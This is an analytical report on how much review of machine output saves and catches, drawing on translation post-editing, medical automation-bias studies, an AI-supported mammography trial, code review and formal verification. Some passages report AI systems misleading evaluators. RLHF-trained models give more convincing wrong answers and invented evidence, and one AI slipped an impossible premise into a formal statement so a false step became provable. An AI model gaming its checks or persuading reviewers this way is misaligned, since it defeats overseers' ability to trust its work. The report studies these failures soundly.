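QE4PE tested whether marking likely errors helps post-editors. Sarti and colleagues planted 13 serious errors to see how thoroughly the translators checked. In one, they removed the "no" from a statement that a study had found no significant differences, and in another they replaced one enzyme's name with another's. Other translators later counted the errors left in a sample of 148 passages. The table shows both results, with six translators in each row, three for each language.

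| Marking | Planted errors marked | Planted errors corrected | Major errors left, Italian | Major errors left, Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44% | 19 | 24 |
| Words changed by earlier post-editors | 65% | 63% | 6 | 32 |
| Words the translation system was unsure of | 100% | 60% | 42 | 18 |
| Words chosen by a system trained on human error annotations | 62% | 60% | 28 | 30 |

The unedited drafts had 55 major errors in Italian and 39 in Dutch.

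Professional translators without markings missed more than half of the planted errors. Those with markings did better but still missed more than a third even when every planted error was marked. The missing "no" was particularly hard to catch. Three of the six translators without markings restored it, but only two of the six who had it marked based on the translation system's uncertainty did.

Markings did not reliably improve the finished texts. In Italian, texts with markings based on earlier post-editors' changes had far fewer major errors than unmarked texts, but texts with either kind of automatic marking had more errors. In Dutch, only texts with markings based on the system's uncertainty had fewer errors than unmarked texts. With three translators in each group, one careful or careless person could account for much of this variation.

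Most of the translators said the markings did not help them find errors they would otherwise have missed, but the results for planted errors suggest the markings helped somewhat. Some translators complained that marked words were often correct, and some ignored the markings after noticing real errors that were unmarked.

Sarti and colleagues found no clear relationship between how fast translators worked and how much they improved the text, so an employer can't identify careless reviewers from their speed alone.

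### Automation bias

Reviewers can also miss errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion because a machine made it, even when other information contradicts it. Researchers first described this bias in aviation. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews several recent experiments with doctors.

In one of them, 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion while a supposed AI product suggested a rating. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

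| Radiologists | Rated correctly after a correct suggestion | Rated correctly after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. The figures probably exaggerate the danger in a clinic, because nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, far more than for systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the ratings. The study also compared ratings made with wrong suggestions to ratings made with correct ones, which may themselves have helped, so it doesn't show how well the radiologists would have done alone.

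AI can also mislead reviewers when it marks nothing. In another experiment, ten readers from the British screening service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI. When working alone, the readers found a median of 71 percent of the cancers that the AI missed, compared with 39 percent when they had its help. The test was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but it suggests that some readers assume an unmarked image is free of cancer.

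Training does not always prevent the problem. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. A language model advised them on six written cases, and the researchers put serious errors into the advice on three of the cases for half of the physicians. Those physicians reasoned less accurately than the others. Since everyone had taken the course, the trial can't show whether the training reduced the effect.

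In a further experiment, researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice and attributed it to either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced the physicians' accuracy by a similar amount in both cases, so its coming from a machine may not be the main cause of the drop.

People also fail to use correct advice. In a trial with 50 physicians, the median score on difficult written cases was 76 percent for those who could consult GPT-4 and 74 percent for those who couldn't. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. Sánchez suggests that the effort of checking may explain why AI helps more with images. A radiologist can check a marked spot by looking at it, but checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

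#### Why fluent errors are hard to see

Fluent errors are harder to notice than bad grammar because nothing in the wording suggests that something may be wrong. For example, a sentence saying that a study found significant differences reads as well as one saying that it found none, so a reviewer has to check the original to know which is right. Sánchez thinks that confident, fluent language could also increase automation bias, though the studies in the review did not test this directly.

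Some failures are invisible to any individual reviewer. Hundreds of American hospitals were using a warning system for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone had tested it independently. A later study of 38,455 hospital stays found that the system missed two-thirds of cases and that 88 percent of its alerts were false. Doctors saw one alert at a time, so the pattern was hard to notice.

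Reviewers may also become worse at finding problems without AI. After four Polish centres introduced AI for colonoscopies, 19 experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 22.4 percent of the examinations they did without it, compared with 28.4 percent before. The study covered only three months on either side of the change, so a different mix of patients could explain the drop.

### Training on human approval

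Training can also change the errors that reviewers face. Developers commonly train language models on human approval. People rate or compare answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If people tend to approve a certain kind of wrong answer, this training can make it more common.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported such an effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a program. The table shows how often they accepted incorrect work.

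| Task and source of the training signal | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, human judgments of similar answers | 41% | 65% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 47% | 70% |
| Programming, simple automatic tests | 30% | 48% |

The models barely improved at the tasks themselves. Evaluators seemed to be trying at least as hard, since they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. Wen and colleagues found that, after training, wrong answers had more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote.

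The study is now weak evidence. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in its code. They argue the bugs made the training unrealistic and especially likely to reward tricks. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute that training on approval gives models an incentive to mislead people.

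In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), a model trained on feedback received the top satisfaction rating for more than 80 percent of its answers, far more than before the training. In one set of tests, it also made more unverified claims and more often used empty rhetoric, vague wording and statements that were true but misleading. These results describe the model's language, so they don't show how many more errors a careful reviewer would miss. The incentive to satisfy users is real, but there is no reliable estimate of its effect on detection rates.

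### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence that AI can reduce review work without making the check worse comes from MASAI, a trial of mammography screening in Sweden. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram there. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this double reading or to reading with AI support.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that the AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, which determined how many readers reviewed it.

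| Risk score | Readers | Help from the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | one | risk score |
| 8–9 | one | risk score and marks on suspicious areas |
| 10 | two | risk score and marks on suspicious areas |

Only 7 percent of examinations scored 10. Of these, the software flagged about 650 as extra-high risk. Radiologists had instructions to recall those women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

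Radiologists could see the score from the start, but they read the image without the marks before switching them on and looking again. This order may have limited automation bias, although the trial did not test any other order.

#### More cancers found

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. The trial mainly measured how many women had a cancer diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. These interval cancers include many that the radiologists missed. The table combines the final results with earlier ones from Hernström and colleagues and interval cancer counts from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

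| | With AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Detection rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The detection rate is the share of cancers found at screening, out of those cancers plus the interval cancers. With AI support, it was 338 out of 420. Radiologists in that group recalled 83 more women and found 76 more cancers, so they had seven more false alarms. In both groups, 98.5 percent of women without cancer got a normal result.

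The rate of interval cancers was 12 percent lower with AI support, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The trial showed, as it had set out to, that the rate was not more than 20 percent higher with AI support, but it did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers.

The 76 extra cancers found at screening account for about two-thirds of the improvement in the detection rate, and the 11 fewer interval cancers account for the rest. Because the women were randomly assigned, the two groups should have had about the same number of cancers, but the known totals are 420 and 355. Some of the difference may be due to chance. The rest would be cancers that two radiologists missed and that were still undiagnosed two years later.

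If the second group also had about 420 cancers, the two radiologists found only 62 percent of them. The true rates in both groups are probably lower than reported, because neither total includes cancers that nobody has found yet.

Finding such cancers early helps a woman if they would later have become dangerous, but some might never have harmed her, making treatment unnecessary. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of those were small. The other 23 had not spread into the surrounding tissue, and about half of those were of the most aggressive grade. This suggests that many of the extra findings mattered, but the trial did not measure deaths or unnecessary treatment.

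#### Why less reading found more

AI support changed several things at once, so the trial can't show how much each change contributed. The images most likely to show cancer still got two readers. Radiologists also knew the risk score, which Hernström and colleagues hoped would make them more alert to cancer in high-risk images and less likely to raise false alarms in low-risk ones. The marks gave them a second chance to notice something they had overlooked.

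How a clinic uses AI may matter a great deal. Hernström and colleagues cite two studies, from Sweden and Hungary, in which AI raised the number of cancers found by only 4 to 5 percent, compared with 29 percent in MASAI. Those studies used different software and gave the AI a different role.

The radiologists recalled only 39 percent of the women whose images the AI had flagged as extra-high risk. Recalling all of them would have meant up to 400 more recalls, probably most of them false alarms. The review by Sánchez shows how badly radiologists can do when given wrong suggestions, but in this trial they rejected many of the AI's strongest warnings and still found more cancers.

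A post-editor normally has to read the machine's whole draft, and the markings in QE4PE did not change that. In MASAI, at least one radiologist still read every image, but the AI reduced the work by removing most of the second readings based on a risk score. This approach can save time only where people already check something more than once. It also depends on the quality of the risk score, because a cancer with a low score gets a single reader who believes the risk is low.

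Studies in other countries also found more cancers with AI, though they did not use random assignment. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, Denmark's programme found 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings with AI, up from 7.0, while false alarms fell and radiologists' reading workload dropped by a third. In a German study of 463,094 women, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without.

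#### Readings and hours

The 44 percent reduction in MASAI is in the number of readings. The reduction in reading time may be smaller, because the images that still get two readers may be the ones that take longest. Radiologists also have other work, so any time saved on readings is a smaller share of their total working time.

Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading mammograms?*, estimated the time saved in Norway, where two radiologists also read every mammogram. A reading took 41 seconds on average, which they rounded up to a minute to avoid underestimating the work. Even so, screen reading made up only 9 percent of the work of radiologists at breast centres. Replacing one of the two readers with AI would cut this to 4.5 percent, saving 3.3 years of full-time work across the country.

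More recalls could cancel that saving. Hovda and colleagues allow an hour of a radiologist's time for each recall, so if the share of women recalled rose from 3.2 to 5.5 percent, the extra tests would take 4.6 years of work, more than AI had saved.

MASAI had a much smaller increase in recalls. At the Norwegian rate of one minute per reading, its 48,444 fewer readings would save about 807 hours. The 83 extra recalls and 65 extra meetings to discuss difficult cases would take about 97 hours, so the net saving would be about 710 hours. AI support would cancel that saving if it made each of the remaining readings about 42 seconds longer.

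## Which results carry over to the oversight of model outputs

The time savings measured in translation and programming mostly do not carry over to the oversight of AI systems, because they compare reviewing a draft with doing the work by hand. An overseer usually chooses instead between checking the output, using it unchecked and not using it. The evidence on how long checking takes and how many errors reviewers miss is more useful, though both depend heavily on the kind of work.

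### How the cases differ

The table compares four kinds of work on five features that affect how much time review saves.

| | Translation | Code | Reports | Screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source to check against | the original text | a task description, often incomplete | documents and data, often scattered | the image, but the diagnosis comes later |
| Could the reviewer have done the work? | yes | usually | often | yes |
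| Size of a checkable unit | a sentence | a pull request | a figure or claim, but the argument needs the whole report | one examination |
| Can tests replace reading? | no | partly | only for things like sums | no |
| Cost of a missed error | usually a correction | anything from a small fix to an outage | a wrong decision | a delayed cancer diagnosis |

A source speeds up review if it is short and close at hand. A translator can settle a doubt by glancing at one sentence of the original, while someone reviewing a market report may have to search several databases. Review can look even faster when there is no source, but only because the reviewer can do little more than judge whether the output seems plausible.

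Reviewers who could have done the work themselves notice and correct errors more easily, but they tend to gain the least from a draft, as in the ALPAC test and METR's 2025 trial. The people who save the most time with an AI draft are therefore often the least able to check it.

Review saves more effort when the output is divided into small units, because the reviewer can reject one and keep the rest. If each of the 20 sentences in a translation has an independent 5 percent chance of being unusable, the translator has to retype one sentence on average. If the 20 parts were instead steps in a calculation, where one bad step ruins the result, the reviewer would have to reject 64 percent of the drafts. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) suggest in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that AI first caught on for chat, images and short pieces of code because people can check those in seconds.

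Tests save reading time only if reviewers trust them. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 people with experience of code review. For AI-written code, 55 percent said that reasoning through the critical cases themselves was enough evidence to approve it, compared with 29 percent for human-written code. They relied less on test coverage when AI had written the code, and more of them said they would rewrite part of the logic to check it. Such rewriting repeats some of the work the AI was supposed to save. These are survey answers, though, and real reviews may be less thorough.

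An expensive error lowers the saving because it justifies slower reading or a second reader, as in breast cancer screening.

Much of the work that AI agents now produce resembles code and reports more than translation. The output can be long, the agent's instructions are often incomplete, and a mistake in one place can affect the rest. Reviewing such work therefore probably saves less effort than post-editing translations does, unless tests can do much of the checking.

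### Two baselines

Post-editing is worthwhile if it takes less time than translating from scratch, since that is the alternative. Checking a model's output for oversight can be worthwhile even if it saves no time.

In an invented example, an output is worth 120 minutes of work if it has no serious flaw. The chance of a serious flaw is 5 percent, and a reviewer who spends 20 minutes finds 60 percent of such flaws. The table shows the average value of each choice in minutes, ignoring the time needed to repair the flaws the reviewer finds.

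| Cost of a missed flaw | Use unchecked | Check, then use | Do not use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 105 | 94 | 0 |
| 50 hours | −30 | 40 | 0 |
| 150 hours | −330 | −80 | 0 |

When a missed flaw causes a loss of 50 hours, the check takes 20 minutes and prevents an average loss of 90 minutes, which makes the output worth using. Checking is worthwhile once a missed flaw would lose more than about 11 hours. Above 83 hours, even the checked output is not worth using, and the company needs a better check or has to do without the output. The time needed to do the work by hand matters only if someone would actually do it by hand.

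In practice, people often use AI output without checking it. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani cites figures from the company Faros showing a 31.3 percent rise in pull requests merged without review. According to Osmani, nobody decided to stop reviewing, but reviewers could not keep up. In a 2026 Sonar survey of more than 1,100 developers, only 48 percent said they always verified AI-written code before committing it. Faros and Sonar both sell products to software teams, so they have an interest in presenting review as a problem.

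*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes two organisations with opposite policies on human code review. The software company StrongDM tells its AI agents that people must not review the agents' code, while guidelines from Debian, which develops a version of the Linux operating system, require human review of every pull request.

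Catalini and colleagues argue that competition will push firms to use AI output without checking it. In their model, the cost of automating work falls quickly, but the amount people can read and understand limits how far the cost of verifying it can fall. The most dangerous work is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. A firm may still profit from leaving such work unchecked, because it keeps the gains while others bear part of the damage. The paper is theoretical, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

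#### Work that no person could have produced

Time saved can't be calculated for work that nobody could have produced, because there is no from-scratch time to compare with. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote a 13-million-line, computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. At 500 lines an hour, a person would need about 13 working years just to read it. Review of such work should instead be judged by how much effort a check takes and how many errors it would catch.

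People can sometimes check work they could not have done. It can be practically impossible to find the two prime factors of a very large number, but anyone with a computer can multiply them to confirm the answer. A business strategy has no comparable test, so a reviewer who could not have written it may have to rely on the AI's own explanation of why it is right.

The Swedish mammography trial is a better model for research on oversight than most of the post-editing experiments. It compared the labour and detection rates of two ways of checking, so it needed no baseline of work done from scratch. Experiments that planted errors in machine translations are also useful, because they show what reviewers miss. But a detection rate from translation doesn't carry over directly to code, where the errors are different and reviewers can run tests.

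### A staffing example

Suppose a company's agents submit 200 changes a day and each takes 20 minutes to check. Checking them all would take about 67 hours. Together, the company's reviewers can spend 24 hours a day on checking, so they can check 72 changes, or 36 percent.

Ten of the 200 changes contain a serious flaw, and reviewers find 60 percent of the flaws in the changes they read. If they pick changes at random, they read 3.6 flawed ones on average, catching about 2.2 and missing 1.4. The other 6.4 are among the changes that nobody reads, which the company can release or leave in a growing queue. Even if reviewers read everything, they would catch only six of the ten.

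Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company, and the median respondent reported spending six to ten hours a week on review. If each person reviews for eight hours a week, it takes 15 people to provide 24 hours of review per working day and 42 people to provide 67 hours.

The next table varies only the time spent on each change. The last column gives the detection rate at which reviewers would catch no more flaws than in the original example.

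| Minutes per change | Share of changes read | Flaws caught at 60% detection | Detection rate that catches 2.2 flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 24% | 1.4 | 90% |
| 20 | 36% | 2.2 | 60% |
| 15 | 48% | 2.9 | 45% |
| 10 | 72% | 4.3 | 30% |

Reviewers who halve their time per change catch twice as many flaws per hour if they stay equally accurate, but no more than before if their detection rate also halves.

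Many firms seem to have responded to the extra code by reading it more quickly. In *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say...*, Kerner (2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, run by the publisher LeadDev and sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. Although 82 percent of respondents said that developers manually review most or all AI-written code, 58 percent said they understand the intent of a change but not every detail. Another 11 percent said they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests.

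### Smaller changes

Small changes are easier for a reviewer to understand than large ones. Rahman and colleagues found that keeping an AI-written pull request small makes reviewers more willing to trust it. They also cite an experiment with 385 developers in which people accepted more incorrect code when it was more complex. Changes seem to be getting bigger, as 67 percent of respondents to the LeadDev survey said their pull requests had grown.

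Splitting a change helps if each part is easier to follow or if reviewers can skip the harmless parts, but it does not save time by itself. Checking 400 changes for 10 minutes each takes the same 67 hours as checking 200 for 20 minutes each. Splitting can also hide a flaw that depends on two parts together. For example, one part might remove a permission check that a later part is supposed to replace but never does.

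The work of reviewing code may depend on the quality of the code as well as the size of the change. In *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026) had AI agents review and correct 465 agent-written pull requests. For changes of the same size, the agents processed 3.5 to 6.1 percent less text, measured in tokens, for each additional point on a ten-point scale of code quality. This link disappeared when the researchers adjusted for file size, so the agents may have processed less text because the files were shorter. The study measured the work of AI reviewers, and the effect on people's time could differ.

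Authors can also make a change easier to check. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a companion paper by Rahman and colleagues, reports that reviewers want a clear reason for the change, evidence beyond automated tests, and a person who will answer questions and maintain the code. Without these, the reviewer has to work out what the change is for and whether it is safe.

Developers in the survey by Newman and colleagues found that moving review work back to the author was one of the most helpful strategies. For instance, an author might use an AI review to correct problems before submitting the code. This could reduce the reviewer's 20 minutes, but it takes some of the author's time, so total effort may not fall.

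### Sampling by risk

Reviewers who can't read everything can concentrate on the changes most likely to cause harm. In the staffing example, if a risk rule places eight of the ten flawed changes among the 72 that reviewers read, the reviewers would catch 4.8 flaws on average, compared with 2.2 if they chose changes at random. If the rule places only two flawed changes there, they would catch 1.2.

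The mammography trial supports using risk scores. But at least one radiologist still read each image, so the trial doesn't show that people can safely leave low-risk items unread.

Some software companies already reserve human review for riskier changes. Harjot Gill, head of CodeRabbit, told Kerner that most of its low-risk changes go out without human review. He recommends that changes affecting payments, access rights or databases go to an engineer responsible for that part of the system. CodeRabbit also records the defects each engineer introduces, and it requires human review of changes by engineers who have released risky ones without asking for review. Gill gave no figures on how well this works.

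Other firms may find it hard to write good risk rules. In the LeadDev survey, 68 percent of respondents said that reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer checking. Only 18 percent said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how much of the system a change could affect. Only 22 percent said their organisation tracks defects that reach production, so most could not tell whether a risk rule was working.

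A company can test its rule by also checking some low-risk changes at random. For example, reviewers could read the 60 riskiest changes each day and 12 of the remaining 140. After 20 days they would have read 240 low-risk changes. If they catch 60 percent of flaws and found three, those 240 changes probably contained about five, which suggests that about three flawed low-risk changes appear each day. Checking the sample means that reviewers read 12 fewer risky changes a day. The company also has to know its reviewers' detection rate, which it could measure by planting errors.

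### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer can read every change. In the LeadDev survey, 47 percent of respondents said their organisation relies on coding agents to review code that the same agents wrote.

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured how many errors AI code reviewers miss. The study used 90 patches, or code changes, that agents had written for Django, a web framework. All had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests. Using stricter tests and their own checks, Shen and colleagues classified 55 as wrong and 35 as correct.

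Three Anthropic models reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers. The models could read the code and run their own tests, but could not access the internet or the official solution.

| Model and effort | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low | 67% | 6% | 4.4 cents |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 47% | 6% | 9.5 cents |
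| Opus 5.5, high | 45% | 6% | 12.0 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5, low | 65% | 6% | 2.3 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5, medium | 60% | 9% | 2.7 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5, high | 49% | 9% | 4.7 cents |
| Haiku 5.5, low | 78% | 6% | 0.2 cents |
| Haiku 5.5, medium | 64% | 20% | 0.4 cents |
| Haiku 5.5, high | 51% | 11% | 0.8 cents |

Even the best setting accepted 45 percent of the wrong patches. Shen and colleagues conclude that none of the settings is a strong safeguard, although two of the researchers work for a company whose software puts every change through an AI reviewer. The study had no human reviewers, so it can't show whether people would have done better.

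A weak reviewer that reads everything can still help. If Opus at high effort performed equally well on the 200 changes in the staffing example, it would cost about $24 a day and reject about 16 changes, five or six of them flawed. People would need about five and a half hours to check those 16 and could spend the rest of their 24 hours on other changes. Together they would catch about six flaws a day instead of two. If people wrongly dismissed 40 percent of the AI's correct warnings, the total would be about four.

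This calculation assumes that people and AI miss different flaws. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence when both miss the same flaws. Two of the AI reviewers in the Django results overlapped in this way. Opus at medium effort rejected 29 of the 55 wrong patches and Haiku at high effort rejected 27, but 22 were rejected by both. Together they rejected 34, and they would have rejected about 42 if their mistakes had been independent.

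The true detection rate is uncertain because some of the "wrong" patches may be acceptable. An AI model examined the strict tests and judged that in 32 of the 55 cases, the task description did not require the behaviour that the patch got wrong. It judged that the description clearly required that behaviour in only six cases, and Opus at medium or high effort accepted one of those six patches. No person validated these judgments. Without the 32 disputed patches, the study no longer shows that more effort helps.

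Of the 290 reviews in which the AI accepted a wrong patch, 111 included comments that described the flaw. A person who read the comments as well as the verdict could have caught some of these patches, but reading the comments on every accepted change takes time.

Newman and colleagues found that developers who used AI for review did not report less difficulty keeping up with pull requests. This doesn't prove that AI review fails to help, because teams with the largest backlogs may be the most likely to try it. Time spent checking the AI's warnings could be one reason for a small benefit. In the LeadDev survey, 74 percent of respondents said a person always or usually verifies them.

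AI review may still change what people need to check. Tests and AI reviewers can find many coding errors, but someone has to know what the software is for. Newman and colleagues asked developers about changes in their reviewing, and 71 percent of them said they now focus more on matters such as design and intent. More than half said they spend more effort checking that a pull request addresses the right problem.

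### Machine-checked proofs

A proof can remove the need to check code by eye for a particular kind of error. In formal verification, someone states a property precisely, such as "this program never crashes", and then proves that it holds for every permitted input. A small program called a proof checker confirms each step. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argues that an AI can safely write such proofs even if it sometimes produces nonsense, because the checker rejects any invalid proof. Kleppmann would rather have an AI prove that its code is correct than have people review that code.

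Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a large application of this idea, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to a Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the properties came from existing fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. The proofs cover every input of up to 64 megabytes, rather than only the inputs a fuzz test tries.

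The proofs contain about 180 million lines, but nobody has to read them to know that each step is valid. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed and prepared fixes for them, so the work was useful even where the original code could not pass.

The guarantee covers only 239 specified entry points, the places where the tests call the libraries, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). It also assumes that a simplified model of the processor and operating system is accurate. A library that never crashes can still give wrong answers, for example by reading 3 April as 4 March, and a no-crash proof will not reveal the mistake.

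People must therefore judge whether the proof covers the right property. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), written by employees of a company that sells formal verification, describes several failures. In one, an AI system had to express a false mathematical step in formal language: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The system added the condition that *x* is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and because the premise was impossible, the false step became provable and a proof checker would accept it.

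In one cited study, an agent translated graduate-level mathematical statements into formal code. The code was valid 89.5 percent of the time but matched the original meaning only 60.5 percent of the time. In another study, AI judges missed a quarter of the faults in AI-written specifications, the formal descriptions of what a program should do. AI can't yet reliably take over the work of checking that a formal description matches what was meant.

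Another problem arises when the AI proves something about its own description of a program instead of the program itself, because the description may leave out an error in the real code. Anthropic avoided much of this risk by working on the compiled code. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) explains that this removes the need to trust the compiler or to model each programming language. But people still have to trust the model of the machine.

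A proof saves more reading when the property it proves is short and clear. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, so people can check what Claude proved without reading 13 million lines of proof, as long as the underlying definitions are right. A complete description of what a payroll system should do could be very long.

Some requirements may have no suitable formal description. Wayne (2026) points out in *What TLA+ can and can't check* that verification needs a property to verify, and that TLA+, a language for describing how systems behave, can't express every property. Keles makes a similar point about user interfaces, whose quality is partly a matter of taste. There is also no formal test for whether a report has drawn a fair conclusion from its sources, so somebody still has to read both.
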